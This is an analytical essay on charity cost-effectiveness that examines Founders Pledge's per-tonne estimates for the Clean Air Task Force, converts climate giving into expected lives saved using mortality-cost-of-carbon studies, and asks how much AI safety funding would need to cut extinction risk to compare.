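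CATF started in 1996 with a campaign against air pollution from American coal plants. It pushed for limits on sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and later mercury. Filters for these pollutants are expensive, so some owners closed old plants or ran them less, and CO2 emissions fell too.

Founders Pledge did not give CATF a percentage of the credit for these rules. It asked how much sooner they arrived because of CATF's work. For each rule, the calculation is roughly:

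cost per tonne = CATF's spending ÷ (tonnes avoided per year × years by which CATF brought the rule forward)

Founders Pledge's realistic estimate for the coal plant rules was 18 months, with a low of 9 months and a high of 4 years. CATF thought this was far too low and suggested it could have been ten years. Founders Pledge labelled several entries in its spreadsheet as subjective. Across all the campaigns it examined, Founders Pledge estimated that CATF had prevented a tonne of emissions for around $1.

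The estimated cost per tonne depends strongly on how much credit CATF gets. Suppose, hypothetically, that CATF spent $15 million on a rule that prevents 10 million tonnes of emissions a year, and that the rule would have come five years later if nobody had campaigned. Crediting CATF with 18 months of those five years, or 30%, gives the result of $1 per tonne.

| CATF's share of the five years | Time credited | Tonnes credited | Cost per tonne |
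|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 years | 40 million | $0.38 |
| 30% | 18 months | 15 million | $1 |
| 15% | 9 months | 7.5 million | $2 |
| 5% | 3 months | 2.5 million | $6 |
| 1% | 18 days | 0.5 million | $30 |

The cost is only $2 with Founders Pledge's low estimate of 9 months, $0.38 with its high estimate of 4 years, and $0.15 with CATF's own figure of ten years. If CATF's share was 1%, the cost would be $30, which is not cheap.

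Evaluators usually expect new gifts to a successful group to achieve somewhat less per dollar than past ones, but Founders Pledge expected CATF to do better. It estimated that CATF's future work would cost $5.50 a tonne in the pessimistic case, $0.29 in the realistic case and $0.03 in the optimistic case, as quoted in a discussion of the forum post *Cost effectiveness of climate change interventions*. The realistic figure is about a third of the cost per tonne of CATF's past work.

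Founders Pledge's explanation for this was that CATF's past wins mostly cut emissions from American power plants, whereas its newer work promotes technologies that other countries might copy. One example is 45Q, an American tax credit for capturing CO2 and storing it underground, which Congress expanded in 2018. Founders Pledge estimated that CATF's work on 45Q prevented a tonne of emissions for $0.11, assuming a 50% chance that the credit would have no effect. If that chance were 90%, the cost would be $0.55.

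The 45Q estimate also assumed that carbon capture gets 10% cheaper each time the total amount built doubles, so four doublings would cut the cost by about a third. Solar panels, which factories can mass-produce, have fallen in price by roughly 25% per doubling, or about two thirds over four doublings.

### Why the multipliers multiply

Founders Pledge now explains its choices mainly with what it calls impact multipliers, features of a grant that make each dollar achieve more. Its report *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy* lists eight, including advocacy, neglectedness and the spread of new technology around the world.

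Each multiplier acts on the result of the one before. Suppose a dollar spent directly on clean energy prevents 0.02 tonnes of emissions, or one tonne for every $50. If a dollar of advocacy moves $10 of public money, it prevents 0.2 tonnes. If that money goes to a neglected technology where it does three times as much good, the total is 0.6 tonnes. If other countries then adopt the technology and the effect grows fivefold, the total is 3 tonnes, or $0.33 a tonne. These numbers are invented, but the result is close to the $0.29 estimate for CATF, which shows that no single multiplier has to be enormous.

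The first multiplier is that a small grant can influence a large public budget. The EU is negotiating about €700 billion of climate and environmental money for 2028–2034, according to Founders Pledge. In 2025, Founders Pledge gave $1.2 million to a hub that coordinates advocacy for clean technology in Europe. If the hub improved how the EU spends one euro in every 10,000, it would affect €70 million. Founders Pledge has also argued that the indirect effects of American and European climate action can easily be ten times as large as the effects at home.

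Multiplying also magnifies mistakes. If each of the three multipliers in the example were half as large, the cost would rise eightfold, to $2.67 a tonne. The multipliers may not be independent. A technology can be neglected because it is expensive, which also makes other countries less likely to adopt it, so an analyst who estimates neglect and global spread separately will overestimate their combined effect.

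### Who gets the credit?

Dozens or hundreds of groups may work on the same law, and each can argue that its work mattered. If each claimed 30% of the credit, the total would far exceed 100%.

Adding them up isn't quite the right test, though, because a donor needs to know what would have happened without one more gift to one particular group. If a law passes only because two groups with different allies both support it, each of them made the difference. CATF has a decent case on the coal rules. It says large environmental groups opposed its campaign at first because they feared that a new debate in Congress would weaken other parts of the clean air law. If so, the campaign might have started much later without CATF. But Founders Pledge's evidence for those fears comes from CATF itself.

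The case is weaker for the 45Q tax credit, because coal, oil and utility companies also wanted it and their well-funded lobby might have won it anyway. Founders Pledge replied that one credible environmental group can persuade Democrats who would otherwise dismiss the idea as a gift to industry. This is plausible but hard to quantify.

### Could the work raise emissions?

The 45Q model included the chance of failure but not the chance of doing harm. Critics of the credit worry that it keeps coal plants open. A typical coal plant emits about 1 kilogram of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. If it captured 80% of that and earned the current maximum credit of $85 a tonne, it would receive 6.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, enough to keep some old plants in business. A plant that still emits 20% of its CO2 is much worse for the climate than the wind farm that might have replaced it.

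Giving Green answered that coal plants are unlikely to make carbon capture work, and that its real value is in cement, chemicals and other industries with few alternatives. Giving Green also accepted that some plausible outcomes are negative. Founders Pledge said the 45Q calculation hadn't driven any of its grants.

The critics have a point about the model, which assumes that half of cases have no effect. If those cases instead raised emissions by half as much as the good cases cut them, the expected benefit would halve and the cost per tonne would double to $0.22. If they raised emissions by as much as the good cases cut them, the expected benefit would be zero.

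Critics also complain that evaluators favour nuclear and geothermal power over wind and solar. Giving Green replied that it too expects wind and solar to contribute the most, and that most of its planned grants for 2025–2026 support other fields, such as food and heavy industry.

### Past winners and lost laws

Choosing groups by their past successes favours lucky groups. If 100 groups each spend $10 million on a 5% chance to prevent 100 million tonnes of emissions, about five will succeed, and each of those will appear to have spent $0.10 a tonne. The expected cost for every group, including the winners, is $2 a tonne.

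The Clean Air Task Force has led several successful campaigns over almost three decades, which is harder to explain by luck than a single success. Even so, the possibility of luck is a good reason to expect future results to be worse than the past record, whereas Founders Pledge's realistic estimate is that they will be better.

A later government can also reverse a policy. In the Founders Pledge report *This Moment in Climate Action*, Ackva, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe 2025 as a reckoning for climate policy after years of unusual progress. Founders Pledge now considers political risk at each stage between a grant and its global effect. A hostile government can make a policy harder to win, doubts about its future can deter investors, and a later vote can repeal it.

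The risk of repeal affects the estimate less than the share of credit given to the group for the policy. If a tax credit is meant to last 12 years and has a 10% chance of repeal each year, it will last about 7 years on average, which raises the cost per tonne by about two thirds. The loss is smaller if investors build early, because a solar farm keeps running after the subsidy ends, and larger if they wait to see whether the law survives, as many did with American policy in 2025.

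### Evaluators with their own funds

Founders Pledge's top recommendation is its own Climate Fund, and Giving Green encourages people to give to its own fund too. A fund spares donors the work of choosing and can make grants that individuals can't, such as the first money for a new organisation. Giving Green charges no management fee and takes no cut of gifts to the groups it recommends. It asks separate donors to pay its staff, and tells them that each dollar they give leads to $25.90 for climate groups.

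Founders Pledge still has a conflict of interest. In 2025 it put $22.8 million through DEPLOY/US, nearly 60% of the year's grants, and it was one of the first funders of the Innovation Initiative. It now recommends both to the public, and an evaluator that has made such a large bet will find it hard to announce that the bet has failed. *This Moment in Climate Action* also names the heads of DEPLOY/US and CATF as leaders who got it right. They may well have, but the praise would be more credible from someone who hadn't funded them.

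Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund* shows $178 million received and $86 million granted by September 2026. The remaining $92 million or so would cover more than two years of grants at the 2025 rate. The fund had granted $67.5 million by the end of 2025, so it granted roughly $18 million between then and September, less than half of the $40 million it planned for the year. Late grants could close that gap. For now, money given directly to a group on the list will probably be used sooner.

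### What a 170-fold range means

The optimistic estimate for CATF is about 170 times as good as the pessimistic one. Johannes Ackva, who manages the Climate Fund, thinks even this range is too narrow. According to *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund*, he said the 2018 analysis "radically underestimated the real uncertainty in both directions".

The estimate also depends on how a donor averages the range. If the three cases are equally likely, averaging the costs gives $1.94 a tonne, while averaging the tonnes that a dollar prevents gives 11.7 tonnes, or less than $0.09 a tonne. Averaging tonnes is the right method for someone who wants to prevent as much warming as possible, but about 90% of that average comes from the optimistic case. A donor who uses it is betting mainly on a large success that probably won't happen.

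Founders Pledge argues that a wide range of estimates is no reason to give less, because ambitious policies can succeed by a large margin and can't do much worse than fail. This is reasonable for a donor who supports many groups, provided the work rarely causes harm.

It also stopped publishing many cost-per-tonne calculations and now puts more effort into comparing types of work, such as advocacy and direct projects. Donors therefore have no current figure. The $0.29 estimate is eight years old, and CATF has since expanded well beyond the United States.

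A cost of $0.29 per tonne can't be typical. If all $6 billion that foundations gave to climate mitigation in 2024 worked that well, it would eventually prevent about 21 billion tonnes of emissions, more than a third of the annual global total. One year's giving surely doesn't prevent that much. The estimate makes sense only for an exceptional group, and Founders Pledge says CATF is one.

### Offsets and outside checks

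Ordinary offsets have sold for around $6 or $7 a tonne on average in recent years. CATF's realistic estimate is less than a twentieth of that, but its pessimistic estimate of $5.50 is about the same. Offsets often deliver less than claimed, so the real gap is probably wider. If only half of the claimed tonnes are real, a $6 offset costs $12 a tonne. In 2026 CATF reviewed 25 sets of rules for issuing credits for carbon removal from plant material and found that only 28% met basic quality standards.

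Some comparisons mix different kinds of cost. The same forum post on the Climate Change Fund lists estimates that work out to about $3 a tonne for planting forests, $25 for wind subsidies and $500 for solar panel subsidies. These count the money that pays for the trees, turbines or panels, while the CATF estimate counts only what the charity spends, not the publicly funded tax credits. A donor can reasonably ignore public money that governments would otherwise have wasted. If it would have paid for something useful, such as health care, the real cost per tonne is higher than the estimate.

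Few outsiders have checked the evaluators' work. Giving What We Can's *Clean Air Task Force* recommends the charity based on Founders Pledge's evaluation, so it adds no independent evidence. Clean Air Task Force's *Giving Tuesday* (2025) reports that Vox also recommended the charity and that Founders Pledge gave it $750,000 in March 2025.

Charity Navigator describes what CATF and other groups did, but doesn't estimate how many tonnes of emissions they cut or what would have happened without them. Its *Climate Change Fund Impact Overview* (2026), which its partner wrote using AI, credits "CATF's RISE PA program" with supporting $267 million of awards to industry in Pennsylvania. RISE PA is a state programme that runs on federal money, so the sentence, taken literally, credits CATF with government spending.

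Giving Green is the closest thing to an independent check on Founders Pledge's assessment. It did its own research on Clean Air Task Force and recommended the group every year from 2020 to 2023 (Giving Green, *Clean Air Task Force*, 2023). It is a separate organisation, but it shares Founders Pledge's preference for neglected technologies and policy work, so if that preference is wrong, both evaluators will be wrong.

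### Is there a similar evaluator for AI safety?

Nobody seems to publish a yearly list of recommended AI safety charities backed by detailed public research, as Giving Green does for climate. There also doesn't seem to be a regularly published estimate of how much a dollar to a particular AI safety group reduces the risk.

Funders do most of the evaluation themselves. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund publish lists of the groups they support, while Longview advises its clients privately. Manifund's bulletin covers funders and the Future of Life Institute's index covers AI companies, so neither rates charities.

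Individual writers have filled part of the gap. An analyst writing as Larks published yearly reviews of AI safety organisations from 2016 to 2021. More recently, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has published long lists of nonprofits with short opinions on each. Both give reasons that readers can dispute, but neither provides a model like the one for CATF.

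Founders Pledge reports that its impact multipliers are also useful for work on global catastrophic risks. The reasoning carries over easily, but the impact of an AI law is harder to estimate. An analyst of a coal rule can measure what a closed power plant used to emit, and then argue about CATF's share of the credit. For an AI law, the analyst would have to guess both the advocacy group's share of the credit and how much the law reduced the risk.

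## Can climate and AI safety results be measured in one unit?

Expected lives saved, meaning the average over all possible outcomes weighted by how likely each one is, can measure results in both causes. Founders Pledge estimated in 2018 that the Clean Air Task Force could prevent a tonne of CO2e for $0.29. At that price, climate work saves a life for about $2,100, compared with about $44,000 at the price of an ordinary carbon offset. AI safety would match the $2,100 figure if $1 billion lowered the chance of human extinction by about 1 in 17,000. Nobody has measured the actual effect, and reasonable guesses differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

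### From a tonne of CO2 to a death

*The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) gives a central estimate of one extra death by 2100 for every 4,434 extra tonnes of CO2 emitted in 2020, about the lifetime emissions of 3.5 Americans.

A tonne emitted today makes every later year very slightly warmer. Warmer weather kills more people through heat and fewer through cold, and Bressler counts the difference. The calculation adds up the following product for each year until 2100:

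extra deaths = proportional rise in the death rate per degree × rise in temperature per tonne × deaths expected that year anyway

In Bressler's model, deaths from climate change rise quickly as the world warms, from about 100,000 extra a year below 2°C to more than 4 million a year at 4°C. A million tonnes emitted in 2020 cause about 5 deaths between 2046 and 2050, but 40 between 2096 and 2100.

The figure of 4,434 tonnes per death assumes 4.1°C of warming by 2100, well above the 2.7°C projected under 2024 policies. If the world holds warming to 2.4°C, the figure is 9,318 tonnes. Both figures have wide uncertainty ranges. For the hotter path, Bressler's high estimate is one death per 1,500 tonnes or so, while in the low estimate extra emissions save lives because cold deaths fall by more than heat deaths rise.

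*Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon* (Bressler 2025) replaced the old model with one that covers 184 countries, follows deaths until 2300 and uses a more moderate range of emissions. In its model, emitting 7,309 tonnes causes one death if people protect themselves better from heat as they grow richer, for example by buying air conditioning, and 2,542 tonnes causes one death if they stay as vulnerable as they are now. About 83% of the deaths are in low and lower-middle-income countries. Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, helped pay for this research, which is one of the best estimates of what climate work achieves.

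The newer estimate is lower than the old one, but it also covers 275 years instead of 80. Half of the deaths come in the first 100 years, so it takes about 14,600 tonnes to cause one death in that time.

Parncutt (2019), in *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming*, proposed a rougher rule of one death for every 1,000 tonnes of carbon, or about 3,700 tonnes of CO2. The rule counts deaths from indirect causes such as hunger and violence, which Bressler leaves out. Parncutt, who works at a centre for musicology, offers it as an order-of-magnitude estimate and says the true figure could be about three times higher or lower.

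Baldassare, Lute and colleagues (2025), in *Even Small Companies Can Save Lives by Reducing Emissions*, applied similar methods to the climate pledges of 3,084 companies and found that keeping those pledges would prevent 4.4 million deaths by 2100. They calculated deaths with a formula from earlier work by Bressler and colleagues, so their result is not an independent check on that work. They also write that they hope to make companies more ambitious.

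ProPublica and the Guardian used Bressler's 2021 figures to estimate deaths from the Trump administration's reversal of climate policies. For 5.7 billion tonnes of extra emissions, they got 1.3 million deaths on the hotter path and 613,000 on the cooler one. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) called the metric "an exercise in moral posturing, not rigorous science". The agency is right that the uncertainties are very large, but that is a reason to use a range, which Bressler provides.

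### What a life costs through climate work

The cost of saving a life is the cost of preventing a tonne of emissions times the number of tonnes that cause one death. The lowest of the table's three prices per tonne is the Clean Air Task Force estimate. The other two are $6, roughly what ordinary offsets sell for, and $25, an estimate for wind subsidies.

| Tonnes of CO2 per death | At $0.29 a tonne | At $6 a tonne | At $25 a tonne |
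|---|---|---|---|
| 2,542 (Bressler 2025, people stay as vulnerable to heat) | $740 | $15,000 | $64,000 |
| 3,700 (Parncutt) | $1,100 | $22,000 | $93,000 |
| 4,434 (Bressler 2021, 4.1°C) | $1,300 | $27,000 | $111,000 |
| 7,309 (Bressler 2025, richer people cope better) | $2,100 | $44,000 | $183,000 |
| 9,318 (Bressler 2021, 2.4°C) | $2,700 | $56,000 | $233,000 |

The cost of saving a life depends far more on the price per tonne than on the choice of mortality estimate. Going from $0.29 to $25 per tonne multiplies that cost by 86, while going from the most to the least deadly estimate multiplies it by less than four. Since the $0.29 is an uncertain estimate for one exceptional group, a very good climate gift might save a life for $2,100, but a donor should not expect that result.

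### Putting a price on the tonne instead

Economists often use the social cost of carbon, the monetary value of all the harm that one more tonne of CO2 does. It can include lost crops, flooded coasts, lower output and deaths, but someone has to decide what a death is worth and how much to discount future harm.

Those decisions can change the result many times over. In Bressler's 2021 model, adding deaths from heat and cold raised the social cost from $37 to $258 a tonne. The 2025 model gives $237 when each life is valued in proportion to the average income of the country where the death happens, the method the EPA adopted in 2023. Valuing all lives equally gives $380. Adjusting for a dollar mattering more to a poor person gives $3,567, and placing extra priority on the worst off gives $11,839. All four estimates assume the same number of deaths in the same countries. Bressler found that the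 choice of how to value lives can change the answer by a factor of 50, compared with about 4 for discounting.

Carleton, Nath and colleagues (2022), in *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change*, put the cost of deaths alone at $36.60 a tonne if emissions stay high, with a middle range from −$7.80 to $73. The Climate Impact Lab, which produced the study, gives $17.10 for moderate emissions. The study's estimate is far below Bressler's because it valued lost years of life according to local income. In a working version, when the researchers valued every life equally at the world average, their result rose from $38 to $149.

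At the high end, Down To Earth's *US emissions caused over $10tn in global economic damage since 1990* describes a study that estimates damage of $1,013 a tonne, mainly because it assumes that heat slows economic growth year after year. *Conceptual winsorizing* (2025) uses 14,152 estimates from 446 papers to test ways of capping the most extreme ones.

If a tonne of emissions does $237 of harm, a dollar of climate giving prevents about $820 of harm when preventing a tonne costs $0.29, $40 when it costs $6 and $9 when it costs $25. The Climate Impact Lab values the harm from deaths alone at $17.10 a tonne, which is less than the $25 cost, though emissions also do other harm.

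### How far would AI risk have to fall?

The calculation for AI safety is shorter:

expected lives saved per dollar = fall in the probability of catastrophe × lives at stake ÷ dollars spent

If $1 billion lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, and about 8 billion people were alive, it would save 800,000 expected lives at $1,250 each. Since nobody knows the fall, it's more useful to ask how large it would need to be:

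fall needed = lives that the same money would save through climate work ÷ lives at stake

At $0.29 a tonne, $1 billion would prevent about 3.4 billion tonnes of emissions. At 7,309 tonnes per death, that would save 472,000 lives. Cutting the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by 0.006 percentage points, or 1 in 17,000, would save the same expected number of lives. At $6 a tonne, the equivalent reduction is 1 in 350,000, and at $25 it is 1 in 1.5 million.

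No climate charity could spend $1 billion at $0.29 a tonne, so these figures are rates. A $1 million gift to the cheapest climate option corresponds to a fall of 1 in 17 million.

Using money instead of lives gives nearly the same answer. Bressler's figure of $258 per tonne values a year of life at four times average world consumption, or just under $48,000. If the average person alive has 40 years left, the lives of 8 billion people are worth about $15 quadrillion at that value. If preventing a tonne of emissions costs $0.29, $1 billion of climate giving prevents about $890 billion of harm. The same amount given to AI safety would match that if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by about 1 in 17,000. The two answers agree partly by luck, because the $258 comes from the hotter emissions path and includes discounting. A donor who prefers the $3,567 figure for climate would also have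 to revalue the lives at stake from AI in the same way.

### Estimates of the risk itself

The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known estimates in the 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from AI that doesn't share human values. These were personal best guesses, usually rounded to the nearest factor of ten.

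In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 talk, Ord described what had changed since his earlier estimates but gave no new numbers, saying that none of the risks had moved far enough to need them. He thought climate risk had fallen because the world was no longer heading for the highest emissions path and scientists had become more confident that the climate wouldn't respond extremely strongly. Their long-standing likely range for warming from a doubling of CO2 had narrowed from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. For AI, he thought competition between companies had increased the risk and government attention had reduced it. The shift to language models had mixed effects. They learn from human writing and weren't designed to pursue goals, which was reassuring, but Ord expected people to turn them into agents anyway. People have since done so, which makes the original design less reassuring.

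Some people think even Ord's original climate estimate was much too high. The forum comment *I think most climate scientists do not predict human extinction from warming* discusses a study that predicted about 6 billion deaths from starvation at 8°C to 12°C of warming. The commenter thinks that much warming is extremely unlikely, and that the study greatly overestimated deaths because it assumed people wouldn't change how much land they farm. But Ord was estimating the risk of any permanent loss of humanity's prospects, which includes more than extinction.

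That difference also matters for AI, because some of Ord's 10% risk could be a permanent dictatorship in which most people survive. If half of the risk were of that kind, a donor who counted only lives saved would credit AI safety with half as many.

### Whose lives count?

The calculations so far count people who will die from heat in 2250, but on the AI side they count only people alive now. Someone might defend this on the grounds that the future heat victims will exist and suffer, whereas people who are never born because humanity died out lose nothing. A donor who cares only about people alive today should drop most of the climate deaths, and a donor who thinks it would be terrible if future generations never existed should count those generations on the AI side.

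In Bressler's 2025 model, 10 million tonnes of CO2 cause 1,370 deaths by 2300, and never more than about 7 in one year. At most about 530 of the deaths occur before 2100, and some of those will be of people not yet born. A fair guess is that a third of the 1,370 deaths will be of people alive today, or one death for every 22,000 tonnes.

To count future generations, suppose the world has 125 million births a year, enough to sustain a population of 10 billion people who live to 80. Extinction soon would then prevent about 34 billion births by 2300. Including people alive today, the total would be about 42 billion lives. The table shows how much $1 billion would have to reduce the chance of extinction to match climate work on each view.

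| Cost of preventing a tonne | Only people alive now | Anyone who dies, now or later | Also people never born, to 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.29 | 1 in 51,000 | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 89,000 |
| $6 | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 350,000 | 1 in 1.8 million |
| $25 | 1 in 4.4 million | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 7.7 million |

Climate does best on the middle view. A donor who cares only about people alive today should be easier to persuade to give to AI safety than one who also cares about future victims of heat. This assumes that an AI catastrophe would come soon, but Ord's estimate covers a century, and a catastrophe in the 2090s would kill few of today's adults.

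The stakes get much larger if we count beyond 2300, but how much larger depends on the risk of extinction after this century. If humanity faced a 10% chance of extinction every century, it would last about ten more centuries on average, with about 125 billion births. If the risk fell to 0.1% a century once people had learned to manage powerful technology, humanity would last about a thousand centuries, with 12.5 trillion births. This second scenario is known as the "time of perils" hypothesis. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, has studied how the value of preventing extinction depends on that hypothesis and on how long any reduction in risk lasts.

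If 12.5 trillion lives are counted, AI money would match the $0.29 tonne by lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 26 million. That comparison leaves out the possibility that climate work also lowers the chance of extinction. Ord puts the climate risk at 1 in 1,000. If that risk falls in proportion to emissions, and the world would otherwise emit another 2,500 billion tonnes, preventing 3.4 billion tonnes would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 730,000. AI money has to achieve a larger reduction than that to do better, however long the future is. If Ord's number for climate is 100 times too high, as some critics might argue, the reduction to beat is 1 in 73 million.

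### Published models that compare causes

In 2023 Rethink Priorities released a tool for comparing global health, animal welfare and work on existential risk, but it left out climate. The tool measures all three by their effect on the total welfare of all individuals. Users enter a range for each uncertain number, and the tool draws random values from those ranges many times to produce a range of results.

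Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a fund in May that relies on a new model. For each charitable fund, the model contains estimates of its effects in six periods, from the first five years to more than 500 years from now, under eight attitudes to risk. Researchers then score every fund under 14 worldviews, each a set of moral and factual beliefs, and work out how to split an assumed $200 million.

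The score multiplies a grant's effect in each period by the weight a worldview gives that period, then adds the results. Even a small weight on the distant future can therefore determine most of the score. Suppose a grant does 1 unit of good in the next 500 years and has an expected effect of 1 million units after that. The grant scores 1 if a donor gives the later period no weight, and about 1,000 if the donor gives it a weight of one thousandth. In reply to a reader, Rethink Priorities agreed that results can be sensitive to any weight above zero, but said that using 14 worldviews reduces this sensitivity because some of them ignore the far future.

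This model doesn't cover climate either, although Rethink Priorities plans to add climate funds. The most developed public comparison of causes therefore doesn't yet compare climate with AI safety. Adding climate is technically possible, since Bressler's deaths per tonne, broken down by year, would fit into the same six periods.

Rethink Priorities receives grants from both Coefficient Giving and Longview and says that its analyses are independent. One reader of its announcement worried that many of the researchers had previously worked on animal welfare or catastrophic risks. The reader had asked an AI chatbot to rank the researchers' interests, which is weak evidence of bias. Still, the people who choose the starting numbers in a model like this strongly influence the result.

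### Does anyone know that the money lowers the risk?

Nobody has observed an AI safety grant lowering the chance of extinction, and it's hard to see how anyone could. Evaluators can count trained researchers, published methods or new laws, but they can't measure the change in risk.

Work to reduce nuclear risk still has the same difficulty after many decades. Ord credits funded work on arms control with helping persuade the US government to create New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian warheads until it expired in February 2026. Nobody can say how much the treaty lowered the chance of nuclear war, but few people would conclude it was worthless.

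Climate estimates also involve guesswork. For example, the number of tonnes of emissions that cause one death depends on how rich India will be in 2150. But a bad estimate of the Clean Air Task Force's effect might be wrong by a factor of 100, while the true effect of AI safety grants could be thousands of times smaller than a donor thinks, or zero.

The break-even figure is useful because a donor can judge whether it is believable without knowing how much risk the money would actually remove. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%. To match climate work at $0.29 a tonne, another $1.85 billion for AI safety, the amount its funders expect to give in 2026, would have to remove about a thousandth of that risk. If the chance is 0.1%, the same money would have to remove about a tenth of the risk, which is much harder to believe.

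### Long odds and large stakes

Many people distrust arguments that multiply a tiny probability by billions of lives. They can answer almost any such argument by inventing an even larger but less likely disaster, so always acting on these calculations seems to let anyone with a frightening story take their money.

The chance that one gift changes the outcome for AI is tiny. The risk itself is not tiny if it's anywhere near Ord's 10%, or the 5% that the median researcher gave in the 2023 survey. A single contribution to climate is also tiny. Baldassare and colleagues estimate that a company emitting between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes a year would lower global temperature by about a hundred-millionth of a degree if it kept its promises.

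A small cut in emissions slightly lowers the risk of death for billions of people, so if the central estimates are right, a large enough programme is almost certain to save someone. A gift to AI safety, by contrast, almost certainly saves nobody from extinction but has a minute chance of saving everybody. Donors who dislike that gamble can reasonably give it less weight. If they ignore every chance below 1 in 10,000, they will ignore $1 billion of AI safety giving that is only just as cost-effective as the cheapest climate work. The whole field's effect over ten years might be above that threshold, though, and there's no obvious reason to judge the $1 billion alone.

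Unlikely outcomes also affect estimates for causes with better data. Rethink Priorities found that even for fairly simple short-term projects, much of the expected value came from unlikely combinations of extreme inputs. Its *Causes and uncertainty* explains why someone might trust estimates less the further they reach into the future. Doing so lowers the estimated value of preventing deaths in 2250, whether from heat or AI.

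### Gifts that make things worse

An AI safety grant could raise the risk it is meant to reduce. People trained with grant money may go on to build more powerful systems, and methods that make AI easier to control may also help companies sell it sooner.

Suppose $1 billion has a 60% chance of lowering the probability of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average, the gift lowers the probability by 0.002 points, or 1 in 50,000, which is a fifth of the benefit if it were certain to help. It would do less expected good than climate work at $0.29 a tonne, but more than climate work at $6 a tonne. If the chances were even, the expected benefit would be zero, however bad the catastrophe.

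Counting more future people doesn't remove the risk that a grant will backfire, because it increases the estimated harm as well as the estimated benefit. A donor who counts trillions of lives should worry more about this risk. Climate work can also backfire, though on a smaller scale, for example if a tax credit for carbon capture keeps coal plants open.

### What a count of deaths leaves out

Heat also makes people ill and destroys crops. Bressler's count of deaths excludes those from war, floods, hunger and infectious disease. In the newest models, deaths make up 50% to 80% of the measured harm under the EPA's valuation, so including the other measured harms would raise the value of climate work by 25% to 100%.

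Those models leave out some harms. *Ocean cost of carbon* (Bird, 2026) reports that most estimates ignore damage to the ocean. *A Breathtaking Gap in the Social Cost of Carbon* (2026) estimates that illness adds $7.82 a tonne, about 3% of the $237 figure. Burning less coal also gives people cleaner air within months, a benefit that doesn't depend on the climate.

Kaufman (2026) argues more broadly in *What economists just don't get about climate change* that economists tend to ask how much it costs to prevent the next tonne of emissions, while advocates want to change whole energy systems so that emissions fall towards zero over decades. A subsidy that looks expensive per tonne today might be cheap if it helps to bring about that change. Donors who fund this kind of change therefore have good reason to doubt the $25 and $6 columns, though the $0.29 estimate already tries to include such effects.

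If all of this makes climate work five times as valuable as the heat deaths alone, AI safety giving would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 3,400 per $1 billion to match climate work at $0.29 a tonne, and by 1 in 70,000 to match it at $6 a tonne. The comparison also leaves out some AI harms, such as accidents that kill thousands instead of everyone, so the value of AI safety work should be adjusted upward too.

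### Which inputs decide the answer?

The answer depends mostly on the chance of an AI catastrophe and how far money can reduce it. The table shows the cost per expected life saved, among the 8 billion people alive now, if donors doubled the $1.85 billion expected in 2026.

| Chance of AI killing everyone | The extra money removes 0.1% of the risk | The extra money removes 1% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
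| 10% | $2,300 | $230 |
| 1% | $23,000 | $2,300 |
| 0.1% | $230,000 | $23,000 |

At the top right, AI safety costs less per life than even the most optimistic climate estimate, while at the bottom left it costs more than wind subsidies. In between, the comparison depends on which climate option the donor would otherwise choose, and for many donors only the $2,100 estimate is competitive.

Moral choices affect the comparison less than people often expect, unless they bring in the very distant future. Counting everyone who might live by 2300, instead of only people alive now, makes the case for AI safety less than twice as strong, because it adds future victims of heat as well as people whom extinction would prevent from being born. Valuing lives by income can change the social cost of carbon a great deal, but it changes the comparison less. It lowers the climate figure from $380 to $237 because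 most victims of heat are poor. It hardly affects the AI figure because extinction would kill rich and poor alike, so the average value of a life would stay the same.

Counting years of life instead of lives could change the comparison, because heat is especially dangerous to people who are old or ill, while extinction would kill children too. If a typical victim of heat loses 10 years of life and a typical victim of extinction loses 40, the switch multiplies the estimated value of AI safety relative to climate giving by four. Both figures are guesses. Better data on the ages of heat victims could improve the first, but no similar data exist for how much a grant reduces AI risk.

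## What did climate funders learn, and does it apply to AI safety?

Climate funders learned most from their defeats. In 2007 several large foundations adopted a plan centered on a federal limit on emissions, but the Senate never voted on one. In 2022 Congress passed the largest climate law in the country's history, then cut much of it in 2025.

AI safety donors can apply some of these lessons, especially those about political support and backing a single plan. The most hopeful lesson is that solar panels and electric cars kept spreading after policy failed because they had become cheap. It is also the hardest to apply to AI safety, because advanced AI has no cheap, safe substitute.

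### One plan for the whole field

Six foundations, including Hewlett and Packard, paid for a joint climate strategy, California Environmental Associates' *Design to Win* (2007). It drew on more than 150 experts and set the goal of cutting yearly emissions by 30 billion tonnes by 2030, about half of what the world would otherwise emit. The consultants estimated that foundations gave about $200 million a year to climate, and asked for another $600 million.

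The consultants thought new coal plants were the most urgent danger, since each would run for more than 50 years. They also called a cap on carbon essential. Under cap and trade, a government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. They warned that pricing carbon wouldn't be enough by itself, because more than 30% of the necessary cuts would cost more than the likely carbon price.

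In 2008 Hewlett committed $500 million, the largest grant in its history, to help create ClimateWorks, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics*. The idea of pooling money this way came from the Energy Foundation, which Rockefeller, Pew and MacArthur set up in 1991.

Critics disliked the control this gave a small staff. *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years* (Nisbet, 2018) reports their claim that the Energy Foundation warned groups questioning its strategy that they might lose their funding. Other researchers examined the network's grants and found more variety than the critics acknowledged.

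### Why the 2010 climate bill failed

Between 2008 and 2011 the foundations that followed the plan gave more than $368 million, and 25 groups received over half of it. Most were national organisations of lawyers and policy analysts, such as the Environmental Defense Fund. The money also funded efforts to close coal plants and reach an international agreement, so it's unclear how much supported cap and trade.

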